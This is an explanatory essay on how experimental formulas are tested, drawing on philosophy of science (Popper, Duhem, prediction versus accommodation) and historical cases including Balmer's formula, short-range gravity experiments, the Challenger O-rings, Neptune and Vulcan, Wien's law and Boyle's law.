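Replacing the 2 with a 1 gives a series in the far ultraviolet that starts at 121.5 nm, and replacing it with a 3 gives one in the infrared that starts at 1,875 nm. Theodore Lyman reported the first ultraviolet line in 1906 and Friedrich Paschen found infrared lines in 1908, both at the wavelengths the formula predicted. This extension did not follow from the four visible lines alone. Changing only the 4 in Balmer's version to a 9 would have given an infrared series starting at 833 nm.

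### Does it matter which lines Balmer used?

Balmer chose his formula to fit the first four lines, so it was almost certain to match them. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates the data it was built to fit and predicts other data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction in the early literature was a consequence that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed. By that standard, Balmer predicted none of Huggins's lines, because Huggins had measured them about five years earlier.

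In most recent work, the criterion is instead which data the theorist used. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) adopts the philosopher Roger White's 2003 definitions. A theory that entails a true piece of data accommodates it if someone constructed the theory to entail it, and predicts it if not. By this standard Huggins's lines were predictions, since Balmer hadn't used them.

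It isn't obvious why it should matter which lines Balmer looked at first. White remarks that a theory is a proposition, so nobody can mould it into shape, and he compares theorising to "*selecting* a theory off the platonic library shelf". Balmer's formula has the same consequences and fits the same lines regardless of where he started.

The most extreme view is that only predictions support a theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls this naive predictivism and shows that it has absurd results. Suppose a physicist adjusts Balmer's constant to 364.60 to fit all the modern measurements. The new formula accommodates every line, so on this view it has no support, while the less accurate original is still well supported. Strong predictivism, which says that prediction is better in itself, avoids this result, but Dellsén objects that it makes a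 theory's origin matter in a way that no existing account of evidence explains.

White defends a weaker view. He argues that a theory's success with data the theorist didn't use is a sign that the theorist's method for choosing theories is reliable, since an unreliable method would succeed there only by luck. Success with data the theorist set out to fit is not such a sign, because even a poor method can achieve it.

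Overfitting provides a more specific reason to prefer predictions. A cubic in m can match Ångström's four wavelengths exactly, but at m = 7 it gives about 324 nm, more than 70 nm from the real line. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. An outsider who sees only a close fit may not know whether the scientist took precautions, and a successful prediction is evidence that they did. If the outsider can check the method directly, for example by confirming that the scientist used Akaike's criterion, this reason becomes much weaker.

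Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage too. Someone who already holds a theory has a motive to fake or adjust data to fit it, but data collected before the theory existed can't have been faked for that purpose. Huggins's lines have both advantages, because Balmer hadn't used them and Huggins couldn't have adjusted his readings to suit a formula published years later.

Like severity, White's account and Hitchcock and Sober's account imply that it is better to test a formula on readings kept out of the fitting, or on new ones.

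### Gaps, edges and distant values

If the quantity changes smoothly, gaps inside the tested range are poor places to look for errors. The cubic rivals of y = 2x, for instance, stay much closer to it at x = 2.5 than at x = 4. But gaps are still worth testing, because people will mostly use the formula inside the range, and the quantity may change unexpectedly between tested values. Water has almost exactly the same density at 0 °C and 8 °C but is densest at about 4 °C, so someone who had measured only at 0 °C and 8 °C might think that the density didn't change between them.

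A smooth rival formula has more room to diverge just past the edge of the tested range, where the experimenter still understands the conditions well. If the spring formula works at 10 cm and fails at 11 cm, she knows roughly where it starts to fail. After a bad reading at 50 cm, she wouldn't know where the failure began, and it might not matter to anyone who never stretches the spring that far.

Testing a value far from those already tested is most useful when the formula passes, because a small error in the formula's shape would probably have grown large enough to notice. Newton's law of gravity, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, has passed such a test. Physics World's *Newton's law describes gravity on cosmological scales, galaxy clusters reveal* (2026) reports that astronomers measured the gravitational acceleration of galaxy clusters and found that the law holds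 over hundreds of millions of light-years.

Experimenters can also keep the main quantity within its tested range and change something else. For Dolbear's cricket formula, the species turned out to matter as well as the temperature. For gravity, experimenters can change the masses. Adrien (2026), in *La gravité mesurée entre deux masses de seulement 7,6 milligrammes*, reports measuring the attraction between two objects of 7.6 milligrams each. It is especially worthwhile to change a condition that happened to stay the same in all the earlier tests, since those tests could not have shown whether it matters.

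A related check is to look for an effect where there should be none. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of economists who look for a law's effects in the years before it came into force. If the effects seem to be there already, something else is causing them.

When a formula has a serious rival, the best value to test is usually the one where their predictions differ most relative to the measurement error. At x = 4, one formula gives 8 and the other 14, a difference large enough to distinguish them even with the cheap gauge.

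### Gravity at short distances

For a long time physicists had little reason to test gravity below a few centimetres. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026), a physicist's memoir, describes a 1985 experiment at distances from 2 to 105 cm, which was still the most precise laboratory test at the end of the 1980s. Laboratory tests below 2 cm had hardly begun. Yet physicists generally assume that the inverse-square law holds down to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m. Gratta (2026) calls this "a bold assumption" in *Testing Gravity at Short Distance*.

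In 1998 Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed a rival theory in which space has extra dimensions that are curled up but fairly large. Gravity would then become much stronger at distances smaller than those dimensions, starting at around 0.1 mm in one version of the theory. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) reports that most of the experiments below 1 cm came after this proposal.

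An experiment can't show that the deviation from Newton's law is exactly zero, so physicists report how large it could still be. They usually add a second term to Newton's formula for the gravitational energy of two masses:

V = −(Gm₁m₂/r)(1 + αe^(−r/λ)).

Here G is Newton's constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. The number α is the strength of the extra force compared with gravity, and λ is now its range, the distance over which it fades. If α is zero, this is Newton's formula. For each possible range, the experimenters work out the largest α compatible with their readings. These values form a curve, and the experiment rules out the stronger forces above it.

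For two small masses, the extra force as a fraction of the Newtonian force is α(1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ). Suppose α is 1 and the distance r is 52 micrometres (µm), about the thickness of a thin human hair. An extra force with a range λ of 100 µm would add about 90% to the attraction. With a range of 10 µm it would add 3.4%, and with a range of 5 µm only 0.035%. As Murata and colleagues explain, an experiment rapidly loses sensitivity to forces with a range below its smallest distance, because such forces are already very weak at that distance.

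G is an adjustable parameter, since no theory gives its value. An experimenter who measured gravity at one distance could mistake an error in G for a new force. Many experiments therefore compare the force at two distances, so that G cancels out. These experiments can't detect an extra force with a range much greater than both distances, because it would look like a slightly larger G.

In *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (2020), Lee, Adelberger and colleagues measured gravity between two platinum discs with gaps from 52 µm to 3.0 mm. The upper disc hung from a fibre and the lower one rotated. Both had patterns of holes, so the lower disc's gravity twisted the upper one back and forth as the holes went past. A thin metal foil between the discs blocked electrical forces.

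Newton's law fitted the readings very well. Lee and colleagues concluded, with 95% confidence, that any extra force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 µm. This limit is weaker than you might expect from the figures for small masses, because much of the material in the discs was more than 52 µm apart.

The experimenters also had to make sure that nothing else was producing or hiding a deviation. They had not published the results from an earlier version of the experiment because they saw hints of an error they couldn't identify. In the new version they varied the temperature and the electric and magnetic fields, and found that slight magnetism in the platinum contributed about 1% of one of the signals. They subtracted this before comparing the readings with Newton's law.

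In *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation*, Venugopalan, Hardy and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested a much smaller separation. They used a laser to hold up a glass bead about a hundredth of a millimetre wide and moved a patterned block of gold and silicon back and forth beside it. They found no new force, but the experiment was far too insensitive to detect gravity itself. It rules out extra forces with a range of 5 µm only if they are more than about ten million times as strong as gravity. Venugopalan and colleagues say that nobody has directly measured gravity between surfaces less than 52 µm apart, so the 2020 experiment is still the closest direct measurement.

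Other methods test much smaller distances but set even weaker limits. Murata and colleagues estimate that measurements on atoms exclude only extra forces more than about 10³⁰ times as strong as gravity, while experiments at centimetre distances can exclude forces one ten-thousandth as strong as gravity. A claim that the law "holds down to" some distance is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the smallest deviation the test could have detected.

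A crude measurement can be enough if the rival predicts a very different value. Some physicists hope to show that gravity is a quantum force by using it to entangle two small masses, which means linking their quantum states. Oppenheim (2026), in *Millimetre-scale experiments can test the quantum nature of spacetime*, proves that in a broad class of theories where gravity is not quantum, it can entangle two masses on opposite sides of a plane only if their densities are smeared out over about the distance between them. This smearing would make the attraction roughly ten times weaker than Newton's law predicts. Measuring the force at that distance to within tens of per cent could therefore rule out this explanation of the entanglement.

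### The Challenger launch

Physicists can choose the next distance to test, but sometimes people have to decide about an untested value overnight. On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the space shuttle Challenger's launch the next day was 31 °F. The joints in its booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. On the coldest earlier launch, the joints had been at 53 °F.

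Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 °F, the limit of their experience. NASA managers found the evidence unconvincing, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the accident and concluded that gas had leaked through one of the joints.

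Before the launch, discussion of earlier flights had focused on those with O-ring damage. The commission's report plots these seven flights, which launched at 53 to 75 °F, and shows no clear pattern between temperature and damage. The plot leaves out the sixteen flights without damage, all launched at 66 °F or above. Of all 23 flights, the four launched below 65 °F all had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones.

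A plot of only the damaged flights might show whether cold makes damage worse. But every flight on it has damage, so it has no severity as a test of the claim that temperature makes no difference to how often O-rings are damaged. The full set of 23 flights does test this claim. If seven flights had damage and temperature made no difference, the chance that those seven would include the four coldest is 969 in 245,157, or about 0.4%. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line at 65 °F comes from looking at the data.

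In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a formula to all 23 flights. If p is the chance of damage to each of the six main O-rings in these joints and T is the temperature in °F, one version is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T.

The formula gives p = 26% at 53 °F and 82% at 31 °F, or about five damaged O-rings out of six. Damaged O-rings did not always lead to disaster, so the statisticians also estimated the chance that a joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31 °F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60 °F.

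These figures are extrapolated to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch and are very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the chance of damage at 31 °F runs from under 20% to about 99%. Dalal and colleagues also knew how the flight had ended when they chose what to analyse. Even without an accurate figure, NASA could see that a launch at 31 °F would be unlike any earlier one, and the flight records gave no good reason to think it would be safe.

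Engineers could also learn how O-rings behave in the cold without launching a shuttle. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-ring material between metal plates, then moved the plates slightly apart to see how quickly the rubber sprang back. At 100 °F it stayed in contact with the plates. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

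## Deciding what to do when a new value disagrees

A measurement at a new value can disagree with a formula even when the formula is correct. Suppose the experimenter stretches her spring to 8 cm, where F = 50 N/m × x gives 4.00 N, and the gauge shows 4.20 N every time. The result is 5% above the prediction, and she had claimed an accuracy of 1%. But to expect a reading of 4.00 N, she also had to assume that the gauge and the ruler are accurate, that the spring isn't rubbing against its support, that the laboratory is at 20 °C, and that nobody has damaged the spring since last week. Any of these assumptions could be wrong instead of the formula.

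### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that physicists always need theory in the laboratory, because without it they couldn't adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. When a prediction fails, they learn that there is "at least one error" among the statements they used, but not where it is.

One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton supposed that transparent materials attract them at very short distances, which implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, thought it would settle whether light consists of projectiles. Duhem disagreed, because the prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles. He believed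 that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body. The doctor can't take the patient apart and examine each piece, as a watchmaker can with a stopped watch.

Someone testing an experimental formula can often check the parts separately, as the watchmaker does. She can hang a 408 g mass from the gauge, which should then show 4.00 N. She can check the ruler, since her formula gives 4.20 N at 8.4 cm and a 4 mm error would explain the disagreement. She can also return to 5 cm and see whether she still gets 2.50 N. Each check relies on further assumptions, such as the figure stamped on the mass, so Duhem's logical point still holds. But if the gauge, the ruler and the old readings all pass, an error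 in the formula becomes by far the most plausible explanation.

Large experiments need a lot of this checking. *Karl Popper, meet the Hydra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the work behind LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in the United States. One summer LIGO recorded false signals because ravens were pecking at frost on the cooling pipes. Another time, loggers dragging tree trunks three kilometres away disturbed the measurements. The two detectors are about 3,000 km apart, so a local disturbance is unlikely to produce the same signal in both.

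### Popper's rules for a failed test

Popper accepts Duhem's logic, and adds in a note to section 18 that often only "scientific instinct" guides the investigator in choosing which statement to change. The best change may be to a statement that everyone thought harmless, as when Einstein changed the concept of simultaneity. But Popper also says that if scientists add a new hypothesis to well-tested ones, and a prediction from it then fails, they may reasonably attribute the failure to the new hypothesis.

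In section 19 Popper imagines an opponent who lists four ways to save any theory from a bad result: add an ad hoc hypothesis, change a definition, question the experimenter's competence, or question the theorist's. Popper designed his rules of method to block these moves.

The rules would apply to the spring roughly as follows. A refutation has to be reproducible, so other people must be able to test the modest claim "this spring pulls with 4.20 N at 8 cm", and it must pass. Anyone who doubts the experimenter's skill has to do a counter-experiment. Anyone who redefines "extension" has proposed a new formula and must test it from the beginning. An extra hypothesis must make the whole system more testable, except that Popper lets people dismiss a single unrepeatable reading as an error.

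Duhem's example of a falling body shows how an extra hypothesis can meet this demand. Careful measurements show that a body's acceleration isn't quite constant as it falls. A physicist could rework the basic laws of mechanics, but almost all physicists would blame air resistance. That is a good hypothesis by Popper's rule because, unlike "something must have interfered", it has consequences of its own. The deviation should shrink when someone pumps out the air, and it should be larger for a feather than for a lead ball.

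It can be hard to see whether a change is ad hoc. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects contract slightly in the direction of their motion, to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's movement through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Popper used this as his example of an unsatisfactory change, writing in 1934 that it had no falsifiable consequences. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was a mistake, Popper added a note admitting it and claiming only that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory.

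### Neptune and Vulcan

Newton's law of gravity twice gave the wrong orbit for a planet, and both times the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried to save the law by proposing an unseen planet.

The first problem was Uranus, whose observed and calculated positions differed by 50 to 100 arcseconds at the time, according to Krajnović (2016) in *The contrivance of Neptune*. Even the larger figure is only about an eighteenth of the width of the full Moon. Astronomers suggested that early observers had made mistakes, but Uranus soon drifted away from tables based on modern observations too. A collision with a comet couldn't explain why the orbit kept changing, and neither a large moon nor a resisting medium fit the data. The remaining explanations were an unseen planet or a law of gravity that was slightly different so far from the Sun.

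Le Verrier would consider changing the law only as a last resort, according to Laskar's *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune from the Berlin Observatory, 52 arcminutes (just under one degree) from the predicted place. A planet placed at random in longitude around the sky would be that close only about once in 200 times. Anyone with a good telescope could check the prediction without knowing anything about Uranus.

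The rest of the prediction was much worse. Distances here are in astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun.

| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun | 36.15 AU | 30.11 AU |
| Time for one orbit | 217 years | 165 years |
| Mass, as a fraction of the Sun's | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier had given limits of 35.04 and 37.90 AU for the planet's average distance from the Sun, and Neptune is well outside them. His predicted orbit was also too elongated. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) gives its eccentricity as 0.11, compared with about 0.008 for the real planet and zero for a circle. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident", though he later agreed that Neptune could explain the motion of Uranus.

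Le Verrier replied that he had located Neptune through its pull on Uranus, which had been noticeable only between 1812 and 1842, so his orbit had to be right only for those years. He could also make up for too large a distance with too large a mass, but nothing could make up for a wrong direction. His orbit was still wrong, but this is a fair defence of the claim that mattered for Newton's law, that a planet in roughly the direction he gave was pulling on Uranus.

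The problem with Mercury concerned its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, which moves slowly around the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) gives the observed movement as 5,599.7 arcseconds per century. A slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 of these, and the pull of the other planets for about 531.5. This leaves 42.6, with an uncertainty of 0.9. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) reports that Le Verrier put the excess at 38 in 1859 and that Simon Newcomb later raised it to 41.

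Le Verrier considered raising his estimate of Venus's mass by a tenth, but this would have made the calculated changes in the tilt of the Earth's axis wrong. So he proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, later known as Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) gives its predicted mass as about 1/17 of Mercury's and its distance from the Sun as about 0.14 AU. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a body cross the Sun in March 1859, and Le Verrier travelled to his house unannounced to inspect the instruments. Others reported sightings in 1860 and 1878. Each report implied times when the planet should be visible again, but nobody saw it then.

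The astronomer Asaph Hall instead tried changing the law, and showed that replacing the square of the distance with a power of 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's orbit. But the same power gave wrong results for other planets. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave an extra 43 arcseconds per century, with no number adjusted to fit Mercury.

Both of Le Verrier's planets satisfied Popper's rule when he proposed them, because each gave astronomers something new to look for. So Vulcan was a respectable hypothesis, though it turned out to be false. Le Verrier also suggested a swarm of small bodies near the Sun, because astronomers should have noticed a planet crossing the Sun's disc. Without a stated size or orbit, such a swarm is much harder to rule out, and its supporters could have evaded refutation by making the bodies smaller after every failed search.

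The size of the discrepancy also didn't show whether the theory was wrong. An ordinary planet explained the larger gap in the position of Uranus, while the excess for Mercury, less than 1% of its observed movement, required a new theory of gravity. Astronomers knew about that excess for 56 years before they had the new theory, and they sensibly kept using Newton's law because its predictions were still extremely accurate. But Popper's rules don't determine how long to keep looking for a planet like Vulcan. Duhem left such decisions to what he called good sense, which he thought eventually makes one side give up even when logic would allow the argument to continue.

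### Wien's law and Planck's formula

Once the checks point to the formula, the experimenter can replace it, restrict and correct it, or drop it. Physicists replaced the German physicist Wilhelm Wien's formula for the radiation from a hot black body. In 1896 Wien proposed that at wavelength λ and absolute temperature T the intensity is

E = Cλ⁻⁵e^(−c/λT),

where C and c are constants. It fitted measurements at short wavelengths very well. In 1900 Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim measured at wavelengths of up to 18 micrometres (µm) and found more radiation than the formula gave. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum then went as far as 51.2 µm. The table shows how much the radiation at that wavelength rose above its level at 20 °C, in arbitrary units. The two calculated columns use the modern value of c and match the measurement at 1,000 °C.

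| Temperature | Measured | Wien | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 °C | 31 | 63 | 30 |
| 500 °C | 65 | 98 | 64 |
| 1,000 °C | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 1,500 °C | 197 | 148 | 200 |

Wien's formula gives twice the measured rise at 250 °C and about three quarters of it at 1,500 °C. Changing C can't remove both errors, because the formula's curve has the wrong shape. When λT is large, c/λT is close to zero and the exponential is close to 1, so the predicted intensity almost stops growing, but the measured intensity continued to rise nearly in proportion to the temperature.

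Rubens told Max Planck about this result in October 1900, and Planck soon found a formula that fitted at both ends:

E = Cλ⁻⁵/(e^(c/λT) − 1).

When c/λT is small, e^(c/λT) − 1 is approximately c/λT, so the intensity is proportional to T, as Rubens and Kurlbaum had found. When c/λT is large, subtracting 1 makes hardly any difference, and Planck's formula approaches Wien's. Wien's formula is therefore a limiting case of Planck's. For red light of 0.65 µm from a body at 1,500 K, e^(c/λT) is about 2.6 million, so the two formulas differ by less than one part in two million, which no instrument of the time could have detected. Engineers still use Wien's formula to calculate a furnace's temperature from its glow.

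Planck presented his formula on 19 October but did not present a theoretical derivation until 14 December. For those eight weeks it was also an experimental formula, and he had chosen it partly to fit the readings that refuted Wien's formula.

### Boyle's law at high pressure

Scientists kept Boyle's law, although it too fails outside its original range. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that the pressure p of air times its volume V stayed nearly the same as he compressed it to about four atmospheres at a roughly constant temperature. Later experimenters reached far higher pressures and found that pV does change, by an amount that depends on the gas. For nitrogen at 0 °C, pV stays within about 2% of its low-pressure value up to 100 atmospheres, but roughly doubles by 1,000 atmospheres. For carbon dioxide at 40 °C, it is already 1% off at a little over two atmospheres.

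In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed a correction. For one mole of gas, a fixed number of molecules, his equation is

(p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

where R is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. The number b allows for the space the molecules take up, and a for their attraction to one another. Both depend on the gas. When V is large, a/V² and b hardly matter, and the equation becomes pV = RT, which is Boyle's law at a fixed temperature.

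The table compares the two for carbon dioxide at 40 °C. The figures are pV divided by its value at very low pressure.

| Pressure | Measured | Boyle | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 atmosphere | 0.996 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 50 atmospheres | 0.74 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 100 atmospheres | 0.27 | 1 | 0.35 |

At 50 atmospheres the correction removes most of the error. At 100 atmospheres van der Waals's equation gives a value about 30% too high, so the equation also needs a stated range.

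The equation has two extra adjustable parameters, so we would expect it to fit better. But van der Waals also used it to calculate, from measurements of how carbon dioxide departs from Boyle's law, that no pressure could liquefy the gas above about 32 °C. The Irish chemist Thomas Andrews had found that the limit was about 31 °C. Boyle's law gives no such limit, because a gas that obeyed it exactly would never become liquid.

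Someone filling a nitrogen cylinder to 50 atmospheres can still use Boyle's law if an error of 2% doesn't matter. The law is simpler than its corrected form, and the user knows roughly how large the error will be.

### The Titius–Bode rule

Astronomers dropped a formula for the distances of the planets that had once looked impressive. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius proposed the rule and Johann Bode promoted it. In astronomical units, a planet's average distance from the Sun is

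a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on.

| | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The rule's treatment of Mercury was suspicious from the start. If n went up by one for each planet, Mercury would have n = −1 and a distance of 0.55 AU. Setting n to minus infinity instead makes the second term zero and gives the right distance.

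But the rule also passed two tests at new values. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, was within about 2% of the distance the rule gives for n = 6. Astronomers then found Ceres and other minor planets near the distance for n = 3, where no planet was known. Krajnović explains that these successes turned the rule from a curiosity into a working tool. Le Verrier took his first estimate of Neptune's distance from it, which helped to find the planet. The rule's value for Neptune turned out to be 29% too high, which refuted the rule.

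A defender could limit the rule to the planets out to Uranus, where it is accurate to about 5%. But astronomers had already measured all of those distances, so the restricted rule would only summarise known cases. A defender could also exclude Neptune and give its place to Pluto, which Clyde Tombaugh discovered in 1930 and whose average distance is about 39.5 AU. Pluto fits the rule well, but only because the defender has chosen which body to leave out. No theory of how planets form implied the rule for the inner planets and explained its failure further out. Astronomers could drop the rule and lose nothing, since they still had the measured distances.

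### Why the old readings still count

Wien's law and Boyle's law remained useful after they failed because the failures didn't change the earlier readings. In section 79, Popper considers an opponent who stresses that old experiments never suddenly start giving new results. The opponent grants that new experiments may refute an old theory, but says the theory usually still holds approximately where it worked before. Popper shares this faith in regularities but declines to argue for it. Instead, he requires a new theory to also yield the old regularities that had passed their tests. If the sun failed to rise tomorrow, scientists would need a theory that explained both the dark morning and all the earlier sunrises.

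Suppose the old formula is within 0.05 N of every reading between 0 and 10 cm. If its successor must also be within 0.05 N of them, the two formulas can't differ by more than 0.10 N at any of those extensions. So anyone who was satisfied with the old formula's accuracy there will get nearly the same answers from the new one.

A new law can contradict the old one and still leave it usable. Duhem points out that Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws. Kepler's laws make each planet's orbit a perfect ellipse, but in Newton's theory the planets also pull on one another, which distorts the ellipses. The planets are so much lighter than the Sun that Kepler's contemporaries couldn't have measured the difference. Popper says in section 85 that a new theory should contain the old one "or at least a good approximation to it".

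The arithmetic applies only to readings already taken at the tested extensions, not to values between them. If the experimenter stretches the spring to 50 cm and bends it permanently, it may no longer give 2.50 N at 5 cm. A failure at a new value can also reveal that the result depends on a condition nobody had noticed, such as the species of cricket. The formula is then reliable only under the old conditions, even within the old range. Repeating a few of the original readings after a failure is therefore worthwhile.

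### Restriction or evasion

Suppose the experimenter claimed her formula was accurate to 1% up to 15 cm, but at 12 cm she measures 6.60 N where the formula gives 6.00 N. She has checked her instruments, and other people have reproduced the result. She could respond in several ways. To tell an honest response from an evasion, it helps to ask whether she states, before the next reading, where the formula holds, and whether she predicts anything that nobody has yet observed.

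She might excuse the formula by saying that the spring was overstretched. But unless she can identify overstretching without using the formula, she hasn't stated where the formula holds.

She might limit the claim to values up to 10 cm. The restricted claim predicts nothing beyond the original and has fewer potential falsifiers, so a strict reading of Popper's rule would count against it. That seems too harsh, because the formula still gives 4.65 N at 9.3 cm, where she has never measured, and a reading there could refute it. By contrast, the Titius–Bode rule had no untested planets left inside its restricted range. The restriction is honest if she also admits that the claim up to 15 cm was false.

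Or she might add a correction. The force at 12 cm was 0.60 N too high, so she could suppose that beyond 10 cm the spring pulls with an extra 0.30 N for each further centimetre. She chose this number to fit one reading, so that reading can't support it. But she can test the correction by measuring the force at 14 cm, where the corrected formula gives 7.00 + 1.20 = 8.20 N and the original gives 7.00 N.

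Repeatedly lowering the limit can be a way to evade refutation even when each change looks honest. If she lowers the limit to 10 cm after a failure at 12 cm, to 9 cm after a failure at 9.5 cm and to 8 cm after a failure at 8.5 cm, each version states its range in advance and can fail. But she bases each new limit on the latest bad reading, and nothing she knows about the spring explains why the formula should hold just below that limit. To set a limit she can rely on, she needs to find out why the spring departs from the formula, or take enough readings below the limit to see whether the error is already growing.

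## Judging how much a run of passed tests supports

Suppose the experimenter stretches her spring to 1,000 different extensions between 0 and 10 cm, and each time the force is within 1% of F = 50 N/m × x. Most people would trust the formula more after 1,000 passes than after three. Popper thought that passes like these counted in a formula's favour, but he denied that they showed it to be true or even probable.

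### A report with a date

Popper calls a formula in this position "corroborated", meaning that it has passed serious attempts at refutation. In section 82 of his book, he explains that anyone can derive a formula's corroboration from the formula and the accepted reports of observations. Because corroboration depends on a particular record, a claim of corroboration needs a date. "Corroborated by the readings up to Monday" remains correct even if a reading on Tuesday refutes the formula. The formula's truth doesn't depend on the date, so if it turns out to be false on Tuesday, it was already false on Monday.

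Popper compares "all crows are black" with the claim that the electron's charge has the value Millikan measured. Although people had seen far more black crows than physicists had measured electrons, Popper judged the claim about the electron better corroborated, because it specified a narrow interval and so had faced more severe tests. Later measurements put the charge outside that interval. His judgement may have summarised the tests up to 1934 well, but anyone who took it as a forecast was wrong.

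The number of passes matters less than their variety. In section 83, Popper says the first few passes count the most, and later ones add very little unless they come from a new field of application. For the spring, a 1,001st reading in the same laboratory would add almost nothing, while a first reading at an untried temperature could add a lot.

In section 79, Popper says that we call something a natural law only if it has no exceptions and is the same at all places and times. This definition replaces the common assumption that a formula which has held so far will go on holding because nature is uniform. Suppose the spring gave 2.50 N at 5 cm on weekdays and 2.60 N on Sundays. Physicists would conclude that F = 50x was not the law and look for one that covered the whole week, rather than accept a law of nature that held only on weekdays.

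Physicists can use this definition to decide what to look for after a surprising result. But it doesn't imply that F = 50x, or any other formula, is a law in this sense. It also can't show whether the spring will behave the same way tomorrow, because that depends on the spring.

### Why act on the better-tested formula?

The engineer has two formulas for her machine, one that has passed 1,000 tests and one that has failed ten. Almost everyone would use the first, but it is hard to see why if corroboration is only a report on past tests.

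Wesley Salmon made this objection in his 1981 paper "Rational Prediction". According to Norton, Salmon held that we have a basis for accepting a theory's prediction only if the theory is true or at least likely to be, and Popper denies that tests can show either. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1974 that science would have no practical importance if scientists could never call a law safe to rely on. Also in 1974, Imre Lakatos asked Popper to add to his system the single conjecture that better-corroborated theories tend to be closer to the truth. Lakatos admitted that this would reintroduce a little induction.

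In a 1972 note, Popper called acting on the better-tested theory "risky but rational". He accepted that we can never justify believing a theory, but thought we can sometimes justify preferring one to another. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, quotes several versions of this view. In one, Popper says he knows of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion, so the theory that comes out of it best is the rational choice.

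This defends how the engineer chose her formula. But she also wants the machine to work, and Popper gives her no reason to expect that formulas chosen this way work more often. He also has trouble when two formulas have equally good records, as y = 2x and her colleague's formula do.

David Miller, a philosopher who worked with Popper, thinks that people who want a reason to rely on a theory are asking for the wrong thing. The engineer needs a setting that works, and a justification would not make it any better. Tests and criticism help by eliminating bad settings, and she may use any setting that survives. This position is consistent, and it doesn't require Popper to promise anything about the future. But settings 8 and 14 both survive the three readings, and Miller's account gives her no reason to think that 8 is more likely to work. She also can't simply avoid refuted formulas, since engineers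 still use one, Wien's law, to measure furnace temperatures.

Frederick argues that Popper's advice contradicts the rest of his philosophy. Popper encourages scientists to try to refute even the best theory, and a scientist who does this is trying to bring about something the theory rules out. Frederick says that Galileo built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time implied it was impossible, and that Edison made his electric light against unanimous scientific opinion. Frederick concludes that reason permits us to act either on the best-tested theory or against it.

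The examples show that testing a theory nobody has refuted can be sensible. But Galileo would have lost little if his telescope had failed, and a scientist can try to refute a formula while fully expecting it to pass. The engineer's case is different because a wrong setting might wreck the machine. Frederick points out that people can try to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies without jumping out of a tenth-storey window. That is good advice, but only because we expect the law to hold for the person who jumps.

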